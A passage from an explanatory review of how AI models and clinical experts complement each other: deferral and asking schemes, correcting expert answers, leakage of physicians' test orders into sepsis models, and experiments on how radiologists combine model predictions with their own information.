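The advantage nearly disappears under the second scheme, with 3 wins and 22 ties, and distance to the threshold does slightly better when radiologists review half the images. Under the third scheme, no method has much of anything to gain. Across the 240 pairs, however, with 10% review, the lead shrinks to 0.0787 against 0.0763 under equal rewards but grows to 0.0826 against 0.0665 under the second scheme. The simpler ranking may therefore be good enough for some models, and a hospital would have to test both rankings on its own model.

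The comparison with learned deferral is weak evidence about deferral in general. Under equal rewards, the logistic version did worse than choosing X-rays at random, and replacing it with a small decision tree closed most of its gap to the new score. When correct positives were worth 5, the logistic version did much better than random choice and slightly better than the tree. Shah and colleagues accept that a flexible enough deferral method with the same objective could produce the same ranking.

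The model was also surprisingly weak under equal rewards. Random review of 10% of the images raised the share of correct decisions by 3.9 points, so the model alone can have been right at most about 61% of the time. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the original panel of radiologists found each condition in these X-rays, and by those counts, answering "absent" every time would have been right in at least 78% of cases. The model must have raised many false alarms, and the calibration step could not remove them, because it only made probabilities more or less extreme and never moved one across 50%. The regression that adds the radiologist's answer can correct this bias, so some of the apparent value of review may come from a correction that a hospital could make without a radiologist.

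### Readers without side information

The radiologists' readings in this experiment come from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which states that neither the radiologists nor its model had the patient's history or earlier examinations. The experiment therefore measures the value of reading the same image more skillfully, as judged by other radiologists' votes.

The readers lacked the earlier films and clinical context available to the reporting radiologist. One radiologist's original report on an X-ray in this set mentions "decreased pulmonary edema," which implies a comparison with an earlier image or report. The panel, which saw only the one image, labeled edema as absent. Jain and colleagues attribute the 49 such disagreements about edema, and the 65 about fluid around the lungs, partly to this difference in access. A radiologist with that access might change more decisions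 than the experiment suggests, but these data don't show how many.

The score also depends on accurate probabilities, especially near the threshold. In the simulation with the safe action, multiplying or dividing the odds in the updated beliefs by about 2.7 gave 23% to 40% of cases a positive score, although none had any decision value. A hospital with such an error would use reviews on patients whose treatment could not change.

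People must agree on the rewards too. Shah and colleagues ranked the X-rays as if rewards were equal, then scored the results with correct positives worth 5. With a review budget of 10%, this mismatch lost about 30% of the gain. Ranking with the reward of 5 would have selected entirely different X-rays at any budget up to 20%. Agreement may be hard to reach. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that treatment thresholds vary with the patient's condition and with how each clinician weighs risks and benefits, and that there is no consensus on how to determine them.

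Shah and colleagues criticize tests for expertise for measuring the wrong quantity. That is a fair warning against using such a test to assign reviews, but ExpertTest is meant for an earlier question. Alur and colleagues describe it as checking a necessary condition for complementarity, and they say that it does not address objectives beyond accuracy. For yes-or-no decisions, its result is the same however a hospital weighs its errors, so it cannot measure the value of a consultation, which depends on that weighting.

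### Measuring what each party adds

A hospital may want to know how much a model's information would help its physicians, and how much theirs would help the model. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* measures both by how much new information raises the best achievable payoff beyond what one party's decisions already allow. The information can be the other party's decisions, a single feature or a written report. In the paper's umbrella example, getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, so taking one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 1/3. Suppose it rains on 60% of the days when someone takes an umbrella. A forecast that divides those days equally into days with an 80% and a 40% chance of rain adds nothing, because taking the umbrella is still the better choice on all of them. A forecast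 that divides them equally into 90% and 30% is worth 2.5 per day, because leaving the umbrella at home reduces the expected loss by 5 on half the days.

Signals can also be valuable together even when each is worthless alone. If an outcome depends on whether two coin tosses match, knowing one toss doesn't help predict it, but knowing both reveals it. Valuing an expert's facts one at a time could therefore miss a useful combination.

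The researchers applied this measure to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, with blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. Each of five vision models added at least 20% of the total available value to what the radiologists' reports contained, and the reports added value to every model. Blood tests are a better standard than other radiologists' votes because they do not depend on how radiologists tend to read X-rays. But the study does not separate the radiologists' side information from their skill, and the researchers reduced each report to "positive," "negative" or "uncertain." Their main payoff was based on squared error, which rewards any improvement in a stated probability, even one that would not change treatment.

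People may disagree about the rewards, so the researchers compared the models at many thresholds. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for every decision about the same yes-or-no outcome. One of the five models was the most valuable at every threshold they tried, so a hospital could choose it without deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is.

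In an experiment with 421 people, a model with more information to add was the more helpful one only when people could see where that information came from. Participants estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Two models were about equally accurate, but one had more to add because it used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. With no explanation, that model reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points and the other by 6.33. When the display highlighted the features behind the model's additional information, that model reduced the error by 6.94 points and the other by 5.31.

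## Asking for the missing information instead of handing over the case

Ordinary deferral uses either the model's prediction or the expert's answer. When the outcome depends on both X and U, the system may do better to ask the expert for U and then make the prediction itself.

### Why choosing between two answers wastes information

*To Ask or Not to Ask* makes this argument using an example with four labels. X is 0 or 1 depending on the patient's vital signs, and U is 0 or 1 depending on a history that only the physician can collect. The four combinations of X and U are equally common, and each corresponds to a different diagnosis.

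| X | U | Diagnosis | Model, from X alone | Physician, from U alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | A or B | A or C |
| 0 | 1 | B | A or B | B or D |
| 1 | 0 | C | C or D | A or C |
| 1 | 1 | D | C or D | B or D |

The model and the physician each pick at random between their two remaining diagnoses, so each is right half the time in every row. If the router defers a share s of the cases, the system's accuracy is

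s · ½ + (1 − s) · ½ = ½,

whatever s is. Even a router that knew in advance which of the two would be right could reach only 75%, because both are wrong a quarter of the time. A system that combines X and U is always right.

The limit of one half depends on the physician guessing X at random. If the physician always assumed that X was 0, they would be right about every patient with X = 0. A router could learn this from past cases, defer those patients and keep the others, and reach an accuracy of 75%. The example also assumes that the physician cannot see the vital signs. Most physicians can, and the model could add nothing if the physician combined them correctly with the history. The case for asking is strongest when the expert knows U but makes poor use of X, like the expert whose answer was sign(X) + sign(U).

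A system that treats the physician's answer as evidence can recover U from it, even if the physician does not report the history. An answer of A or C shows that U is 0, and an answer of B or D shows that U is 1. The system can then combine U with X.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

*To Ask or Not to Ask* trains two predictors. The standard one, f(X), works alone, and the enriched one, g(X, H), also receives whatever the expert provides, which could be a diagnosis, a degree of certainty, a test result or a whole report. A selector decides from X alone whether to ask. It compares the two expected losses:

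Δ(x) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | X = x] − E[ℓ(Y, g(X, H)) | X = x].

If the hospital can ask about at most a share β of its cases, the best selector picks those where Δ(x) is above a threshold, set as low as the limit allows but never below zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking cuts the error rate from 30% to 10% for a fifth of patients, from 20% to 15% for another fifth, and not at all for the rest. With a limit of 20%, the hospital asks only about the first group. With a limit of 40% or more, it asks about both groups and no one else.

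The paper offers two ways to train this system. The sequential version trains g first and then treats it as the expert in ordinary deferral training. The joint version trains both predictors and the selector together.

In a synthetic test, a simulated expert used two of four features and the model used the other two, so the expert had information outside X. The system received only the expert's predicted label. When it could ask about more than half the cases, both versions were substantially more accurate than deferral, and the joint version was ahead at every budget. The sequential version was less accurate than deferral when it could ask about 30% of cases or fewer, because its training had relied on g and neglected f.

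The second test used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions. The researchers simulated an expert by randomly marking each condition as present, with a probability equal to the share of physicians who had reported it. When the system received only this expert's verdict of healthy or not, asking was no better than deferring. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, it was up to about 5% more accurate than deferral. However, it beat both the expert and the model working alone only if it asked about at least 95% of the images.

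The X-ray result is weak evidence about side information, since the physicians had read the same images as the model. The four shares also pool the opinions of three or more readers, while deferral used a single simulated verdict. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more readers rather than from asking a richer question.

### Correcting an expert's answer

An expert's answer can be inaccurate and still valuable if its errors are predictable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Ordinary deferral would use the forecast unchanged or not buy it at all. Their system pays for the answer H and then predicts

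H + Δ(H − f(X)),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the expert's answer is from the model's own prediction. The system fixes Δ before it sees the answer.

In one example, the outcome Y is −0.3 or 0.3 with equal probability, and the model predicts 0, for a squared error of 0.09. The expert answers Y + 0.2 + 0.1x, where x is a recorded feature between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the expert's uncorrected answer also has a squared error of 0.09, so using it in place of the model's prediction gives no improvement. Subtracting 0.2 + 0.1x from the answer removes the error entirely, which reduces the squared error by 0.09 compared with the model's prediction at every value of x.

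The system must learn the correction from the answers it requests. Early on, an expert may look useless only because the correction is unfinished, and the system can't discover this if it stops asking. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for experts whose corrected accuracy is still uncertain. It also starts each new expert with a correction learned from all the experts together. Under the paper's assumptions, the system's total shortfall compared with the best policy of this kind grows roughly in proportion to √T·log T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

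The researchers compared the algorithm with seven methods that use answers unchanged. On four data streams, its total of squared error and fees was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than the best alternative's. When they raised the fee to 50 times its base level on one stream of weather data, the share of rounds on which the algorithm bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%. Most of the gain appears to come from correcting the answers rather than from choosing whom to ask. At the standard fees, the algorithm bought an answer on every scored round of two streams, and a simpler router with the same correction method did equally well on three of the four.

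None of the experts were people. In one stream they were simulated sensors that reported the real temperature with bias and noise, so they had information outside X. In two others they were trained forecasting models, whose advantage could come from using the inputs better. The method also needs the true outcome after every round, and it assumes that asking an expert does not affect that outcome. That assumption is reasonable for weather, but a physician's examination can lead to treatment that changes the outcome.

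### Matching sources to experts

Sometimes no expert has the missing information yet, but it can be bought. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* presents a method that chooses which expert to ask and which source, if any, to buy for that expert, so that expected loss plus fees is as low as possible. An expert who does worse than the others unaided may be the best choice when given the right document.

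Learning the choice of expert and the choice of source with separate losses can go wrong. Suppose expert 1 has a total cost of 0.10 with no source and 0.90 with one, while expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 with no source. A natural training loss multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the source. In one version, this ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The system therefore picks expert 2, because expert 1's score includes the cost of a source it would never use.

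The paper's method estimates each combination's error relative to a reference expert who works without a source. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and a combination is wrong in 10% of cases where the reference is right and 60% of cases where it is wrong, the combination's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. This helps because every training record includes whether the reference was right, even if nobody obtained a source for that record.

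The gains were consistent but small. On a fact-checking task with retrieved passages, the average cost at one fee level was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a standard method that scores every combination directly. On a fraud task, where the sources were extra details about a transaction, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. The experts in both tasks were AI models, and the purchased sources supplied the information outside X.

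### Deciding what to show a person

*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that gives information to a person, who makes every decision. The system chooses when to show extra material, such as a model's prediction. Let r₀(x) be people's expected loss on cases like x without the material, and r₁(x) their expected loss with it. The best policy shows the material where r₀(x) − r₁(x) is positive and above a threshold set by the budget. A person who has already judged a case can't judge it afresh, so the researchers estimated the difference using judgments of each case from separate people, some with the material and some without.

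People sorting 1,000 emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time alone, but only 76% when they always saw the model's prediction. With a budget of 30%, the selective policy reached about 81%. A policy that showed the prediction whenever the model was unsure never beat showing nothing, because the prediction may not help with a hard case.

The researchers then ran two studies with a combined 545 participants, half of whom decided for themselves when to see the advice. On noisy photographs, participants were 80% accurate when the learned policy decided when to show advice and 77% accurate when they decided themselves. On emails, the difference was not significant (82% with the policy and 83% without it), perhaps because participants followed unrequested advice less often than advice they had asked for (85% against 96%).

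The participants saw the same email or photograph that the policy used as its input, so they had no additional information. A physician who had examined the patient might need help with quite different cases, and a policy based on its input alone could not identify those cases.

### Free-text notes and structured questions

A note can contain much more than a decision to admit or discharge. Alur and colleagues extend their guarantee for an indistinguishable subset S to such text. Let H be the physician's note, and let g turn it into a prediction between 0 and 1. Suppose no shifting or rescaling of g(H) would lower its squared error in S by more than η. Then, for every f in F,

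E_S[(Y − g(H))²] + 4·Cov_S(Y, g(H))² ≤ E_S[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α + η.

So a prediction from the note alone can beat every model in F if it covaries enough with the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients in S have an adverse outcome. Based on the notes, a quarter of the patients have an 80% risk and the rest have a 40% risk, and g predicts these risks exactly. Its squared error is 0.22, compared with 0.25 for predicting the average. With α = 0.005, no model in F can get below 0.24.

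The theorem guarantees less than this direct comparison shows. The covariance here is 0.03, so the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.03² = 0.0036, which is less than the allowance of 2α = 0.01. The theorem also doesn't provide a good g, so a hospital would have to learn one from the notes in each subset, which takes far more patients than estimating two rates from yes-or-no decisions. Alur and colleagues mention clinical notes as an example but did not test the method on them.

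A system can also ask specific questions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets a clinical language model decide a case, request one more piece of evidence about it, or pass it to a clinician. After one request, the model must decide or pass the case on. Separating asking from deferring matters because a missing test result and a need for clinical judgment call for different responses. In the evaluation, the requested evidence came from the case file, which the researchers revealed in stages, so the model was not requesting anything known only to a clinician.

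Asking useful questions is a separate skill from solving the problem. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested language models on planning tasks in which they had to ask for some of the facts. On the easy and medium tasks, the models made almost no errors when told everything, so nearly all their losses came from failing to find out the missing facts. On 58% of tasks, even the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, first proposed a plan that could not be carried out. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models can fail earlier, by not noticing that a fact is missing. When the researchers withheld a cost needed for a decision, models without special training recognized this on only 11% to 43% of items. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples helped larger models, but accuracy never exceeded 87%.

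A model can learn what to ask from the questions experts ask. *FinRiskAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk review, describes a method called Learn-to-Ask that trains a model on records of experts' past conversations and on what was learned later. In a hospital, such records could teach a model to ask bleeding patients about blood thinners, but not to look for a sign that physicians notice without ever mentioning it.

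### How physicians' judgment enters the record

Models can now read much of what physicians write. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model at the University of California San Diego's hospitals that reads patients' notes to answer 17 questions for a report on the care of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers measured the model's consistency by comparing repeated answers to the same question, which doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection from the notes.

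When the model reads a physician's notes, information such as a patient's use of blood thinners moves from U, which the model cannot see, to X, which it can. A recording of the consultation would also include answers that the physician did not write down, and video might show that the patient is pale, but neither would include the answer to a question that nobody asked.

The tests physicians order can also show what they suspect. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers had to establish when physicians first suspected each disease. If no note named the disease, the researchers accepted as evidence an order for a test specific to it, such as the antibody test for cat-scratch disease. A model can infer the same suspicion from the order before the result arrives. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms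 with Language Model Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Agniel and colleagues in which the pattern of laboratory orders predicted patients' survival without the test values.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 42.9 million hospitalizations using only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Its models had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, but they came close to the published accuracy of models with access to the full record.

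This differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information from after the prediction. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review in which 37 of 92 studies that predicted outcomes of a hospital stay had used diagnosis codes finalized only after discharge. Checking timestamps would catch that error, but it would not flag an order for a test, which is already in the record when the model makes its prediction.

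Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much an order reveals. Among patients who are otherwise alike on the record,

P(order | sick) − P(order | not sick) = (q₁ − q₀) · (b₁ − b₀).

Here b₁ and b₀ are the chances that the physician is worried about a patient who is sick and one who is not, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances that the physician places an order when worried and when not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians suspect sepsis in 70% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, and that they order a lactate test for 90% of the patients they suspect and 20% of the others. Then 69% of patients with sepsis and 27% of the rest have an order, a difference of (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.42. If a hospital tests everyone routinely, q₁ equals q₀ and an order gives no information about whether a patient has sepsis, so a model that relies on orders may fail when moved to that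 hospital.

The formula assumes that orders reflect the patient's condition only through the physician's worry and the rest of the record. Under that assumption, Yang and colleagues prove that the model's prediction adds no information for a physician who already knows both. The prediction may still be useful to a colleague, but asking the same physician for a second opinion would partly count the same judgment twice.

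This also complicates tests for side information. If X includes the orders, ExpertTest compares patients for whom the physician ordered the same tests, so the comparison leaves out the judgment behind those orders. ExpertTest might then detect no side information even though the model's accuracy depends on physicians having it. If a hospital removed the physicians because of this result, the model would lose the orders it relies on.

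### Sepsis models before and after physicians act

Evidence from sepsis models is mixed. Yang and colleagues report an evaluation of an early model from Epic, a health record software company. The evaluation used AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 after the researchers excluded predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. On these figures, the model was no better than guessing until physicians had begun to act.

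The updated version performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, though with many false alarms. According to Yang and colleagues, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

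Even this does not show that the updated model works independently of physicians and nurses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes model inputs that include nursing assessments, medications and procedures, which can reflect staff concern well before anyone orders a culture. Stopping the evaluation early also changes which patients remain in the comparison, so a change in AUROC does not exactly measure what the staff contributed.

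### What happens when physicians stop ordering the tests

A model trained on test orders can fail if physicians begin to wait for its alarms. Suppose 10% of the patients in the lactate example have sepsis, and the model learns a risk of 22% for patients with an order and 4.5% for those without one. If physicians now order the test only after an alarm, every patient starts without an order and gets a score of 4.5%, so the model raises no alarm and nobody orders the test. Under the old routine, 69 of every 100 patients with sepsis would have had a score of 22%.

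Retraining on the new records would correct the average, and the model would then give all of these patients a risk of 10%. It would still be unable to tell them apart, because it had relied on physicians' suspicions to do so, and those are no longer recorded.

BEACON, a model deployed in Bern to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, shows part of this pattern. Noori and colleagues logged its predictions for 212 patients. In the hours before circulatory failure, when the predicted risk should have been high, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last lactate test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. A physician could easily take the falling score as a sign of improvement when it only reflected old data.

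The developers anticipated this problem, but evaluations before deployment found only a minor effect. Those evaluations excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst. Still, the Bern data do not come from an experiment in which physicians stopped testing. Physicians probably tested less often when patients looked stable, and those patients may also have had fewer other warning signs.

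BEACON may also influence how often physicians order lactate tests. They ordered one within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or physicians may have noticed the same deterioration independently. If the alarms prompted the tests, they could also raise patients' later scores, because a recent test tends to go with a higher score. Patients without an alarm would then get fewer tests and even lower scores.

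Removing orders from the inputs would not be enough to prevent this. Yang and colleagues point out that a worried team may also measure vital signs more often, so the data would still reflect their suspicion. They recommend tracing where each important input comes from and testing the model on data from before physicians acted, using several definitions of when they acted. They also suggest first running it on the hospital's live data without showing anyone its output. This silent run can reveal missing or outdated inputs, but it can't show how physicians will change their testing once they rely on the score.

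## Whether people turn private information into better decisions

An expert can have information the model lacks and still decide no better than someone without it. The information may be useless, as when a physician learns that a bleeding patient has just changed jobs. It may be useful but misread, as when the patient names a blood thinner and the physician mistakes it for a harmless drug. Or the physician may read it correctly but combine it badly with the model's output. For example, a physician who has already allowed for a patient's low blood pressure might raise the estimated risk again on seeing a high score, even though the score is high because of that blood pressure.

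The remedy depends on the failure. Better training could help a physician who misreads useful facts, while hiding the score could help one who combines it badly with their own view. Past records rarely show which failure occurred, because nobody controlled what the expert knew. The New York bail study, for example, had no record of some courtroom facts and could only offer arguments about them. An experiment can control what people know by giving a fact to some and withholding it from others.

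### Experiments that control who knows what

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw a model's predictions. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers told the radiologists that the model used only the image. The history can matter a great deal in reading an X-ray, because a cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

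Most of the radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the model's predictions and then with them. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding, and the researchers compared these probabilities with the verdict of five experienced chest radiologists.

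Seeing the history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' answers and the panel's verdict by 4.0%, so the information was useful and they read it well enough to benefit. Seeing the model's predictions did not significantly improve their answers, although the model was more accurate than 78% of them and the average distance between their answers and the model's shrank by 18.3%. The researchers found no sign that the predictions changed how much the history helped.

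The gain of 4.0% is modest, and it may overstate the value of the history. The panel had read the same notes, so some of the added agreement could come from the radiologists and the panel reacting to them in the same way. The history was in the hospital's files, but privacy law and practical difficulties kept it out of the model's training data, so it might not be side information for a later model. The experiment can't show what a radiologist would learn from meeting the patient.

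In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022), 664 participants predicted the prices of 24 houses from eight features and a model's estimate. The researchers deliberately gave the model only five of those features, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the rating of the materials and finish, and the type of heating. Its accuracy was 69.77%, compared with 80.63% for a model with all eight. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses. The researchers chose houses so that the features the model lacked raised the predicted price for half of them and lowered it for the other half, so participants could not succeed by always going higher than the model.

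The type of heating is an example of nearly useless information. It added less than one percentage point to a model's accuracy, because the other features already accounted for most of its effect. Less experienced participants gave it weight early on if the researchers had told them that the model lacked it, but they stopped after seeing the true prices. Only 4% of all participants later mentioned considering heating, compared with 62% for bathrooms and 51% for materials.

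Participants used the two informative features well. On the last 12 houses, their predictions were on average $17,841 closer to the sale price than the model's. The researchers also tested whether reminders about the model's blind spots would help.

| What participants were told | Average improvement on the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing about missing features | $17,466 |
| Which features the model lacked, once at the start | $15,560 |
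| The same, repeated for every house | $20,226 |

Neither a single reminder nor repeated reminders significantly improved accuracy over no reminder. Among less experienced participants, the single reminder increased errors. Repeated reminders made experienced participants more likely to start from the model's estimate and adjust it for the bathrooms and materials. Without repeated reminders, some experienced participants dismissed the model entirely, and one gave the missing features as a reason to ignore it.

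Everyone in this study saw the model's estimate, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. The hidden features were also numbers in a short table, which are much easier to use than a patient's pallor. Photographs are closer to what an expert sees in person, and Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and others, in which participants also had pictures of the houses, as part of the evidence that people can use such information. Still, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers have rarely observed a human and an AI together outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone. The house-price experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* suggested that people may also need to see where the two sources differ in each case.

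### How people combine what they know with a prediction

One simple mistake is to give a model's advice the same weight in every case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's estimate is off by 4 in ordinary cases and exact when they know an important hidden fact, while the model's is exact in ordinary cases and off by 10 in the others. Always averaging the two estimates gives an error of 2 in ordinary cases and 5 in the others. A person who knew when the hidden fact mattered could be right every time by using their own estimate in those cases and the model's in the rest.

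*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong of this habit in people with private information. In that study, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced the habit. The paper also cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that many judges do worse when they override an algorithm's recommendation. The outcome of a case doesn't show which of the three failures led to a bad override. The judge may have relied on an irrelevant fact, misread the defendant's manner, or counted a criminal record that the algorithm had already included.

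Agarwal and colleagues used their experiment to study the combining step directly. They describe a radiologist's reasoning with the equation

log(final odds) = b · log(evidence in the model's prediction) + d · log(odds from the radiologist's own information).

The evidence in a prediction is how many times more likely that prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combines the two sources perfectly has b = d = 1 and calculates the evidence using only cases that look the same to them. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the model too little weight. This mistake alone can't make a radiologist with d = 1 worse off, because they still adjust their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough.

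The more damaging mistake is to treat the model's prediction as independent of one's own reading, which economists call correlation neglect when the sources are positively correlated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of patients have a finding, and that for one patient a radiologist puts the chance at 60% and the model puts it at 40%. On its own, the model's 40% is evidence for the finding, because it implies odds about 2.7 times those of the average patient. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would go from 60% to 80%. But both have looked at the same image. If the model usually gives 70% when this radiologist gives 60%, then 40% is unusually low, and the radiologist should go below 60%.

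The equation fitted the data best under the assumption that radiologists ignored this overlap, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would go to about 65%, which is a smaller move but still in the wrong direction. In the experiment, too, when the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, although correct use would have lowered them on average.

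Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the prediction as independent evidence. A negative effect in the table means seeing the prediction brought radiologists closer to the panel's verdict.

| Treating the prediction as independent would move the radiologist | Share of readings | Measured effect on distance |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
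| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, which explains how an accurate model could influence radiologists without helping them on average. But the sorting depends on an estimate of the correct update. That estimate assumes that the probabilities a radiologist states for all the findings capture everything their view of the image has in common with the model's.

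### When it is better to withhold the prediction

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when double counting leaves people worse off with the AI than without it. The paper treats knowledge as a set of independent clues about a number Y. The expert has some of the clues and the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the expert also has. The expert knows how accurate the AI is but treats its prediction as if it were based entirely on new clues, so they count the shared clues twice.

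Accuracy is measured by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the precision of the expert's clues and τ_A that of the AI's. The mean squared errors are

- expert alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- expert who sees the AI's prediction: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Suppose a physician has ten clues, each with a precision of 0.1, and τ₀ is 1. The physician's error is then 0.5. An AI has five clues, four of which the physician already has. If the physician adds the AI's prediction to their own view, they count those four clues twice, and their error rises to 0.528 even though the AI had one clue they lacked. Perfect use of the same prediction would have lowered the error by 0.007, to 0.493, which is 0.035 below the error with double counting.

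Other combinations of accuracy and overlap lead to different choices for the same physician.

| AI's clues | Shared with the physician | Physician alone | AI alone | Physician with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | Show the prediction |
| 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 | Withhold it |
| 10 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Show the prediction |
| 12 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Let the AI decide |

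If fewer than half of the AI's clues are shared, seeing its prediction always improves on the expert alone, however weak the AI is. If more than half are shared, it helps only when

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

With this physician and an overlap of 70%, the hospital should withhold the prediction when τ_A is below 0.8, show it when τ_A is between 0.8 and about 1.06, and let the AI decide alone above that. At an overlap of 75% or more, it is never best to show the prediction, so the physician should decide alone until the AI is more accurate, and after that the AI should decide alone.

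The paper argues that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same kind of data, and concludes that automation eventually becomes the better option if people go on double counting. But in the paper's own setup, the AI can only become as accurate as the clues available to it allow. If only eight such clues ever enter the records, the AI can't overtake a physician with ten. The more side information experts have, the less certain it is that the AI will ever become accurate enough to replace them.

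The case for withholding the prediction also depends on people giving it full weight. If the physician with four shared clues treated the AI as only a quarter as precise as it is, the physician's error would be 0.494, slightly lower than when working alone. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists discounted the model about this heavily and still gained nothing on average, so a hospital can't rely on underweighting to cancel double counting.

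### Whether errors coincide

People often don't know how accurate a model is on their particular task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when they can still be sure of benefiting from its predictions. This depends on whether the person's errors and the model's errors tend to coincide. If the errors are negatively correlated or uncorrelated, and the person can assume that the predictions have at least some positive relationship with the truth, some way of using them is guaranteed to help.

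If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires

γ < δ · (share of the outcome's variance that the person leaves unexplained).

γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between the two errors, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's prediction and the outcome. Suppose the outcome and the prediction each have a variance of 1, and δ = 0.5. Someone who leaves 40% of the variance unexplained can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.2, but an expert who leaves only 10% unexplained can tolerate only 0.05. For the less accurate person, whose squared error is 0.4, adding a fixed multiple of the prediction is guaranteed to lower that error by 0.01 if γ = 0.1, and by 0.09 if γ = −0.1.

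The earlier example, where Y = X + U + noise, illustrates this condition. Suppose the model predicts X and the expert knows only U. Among cases with the same outcome, a high X tends to go with a low U, so the model's and expert's errors are negatively correlated and the expert can safely use the model. If the expert already predicts X + U, both predictions contain X, so their errors are positively correlated and γ is exactly at the limit. No gain is possible in that case because the model provides no information the expert lacks.

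Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that the errors of the two were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. These benchmarks don't measure what happens when the person has information from examining a patient, which could well make the errors less alike.

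An expert who knew exactly how their own prediction and the model's relate to the outcome could benefit from any new information in the model's prediction, however correlated their errors were. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from lacking a record of how the expert and the model perform on the same cases, which a hospital could collect.

### Choosing what to show when the expert's knowledge is unknown

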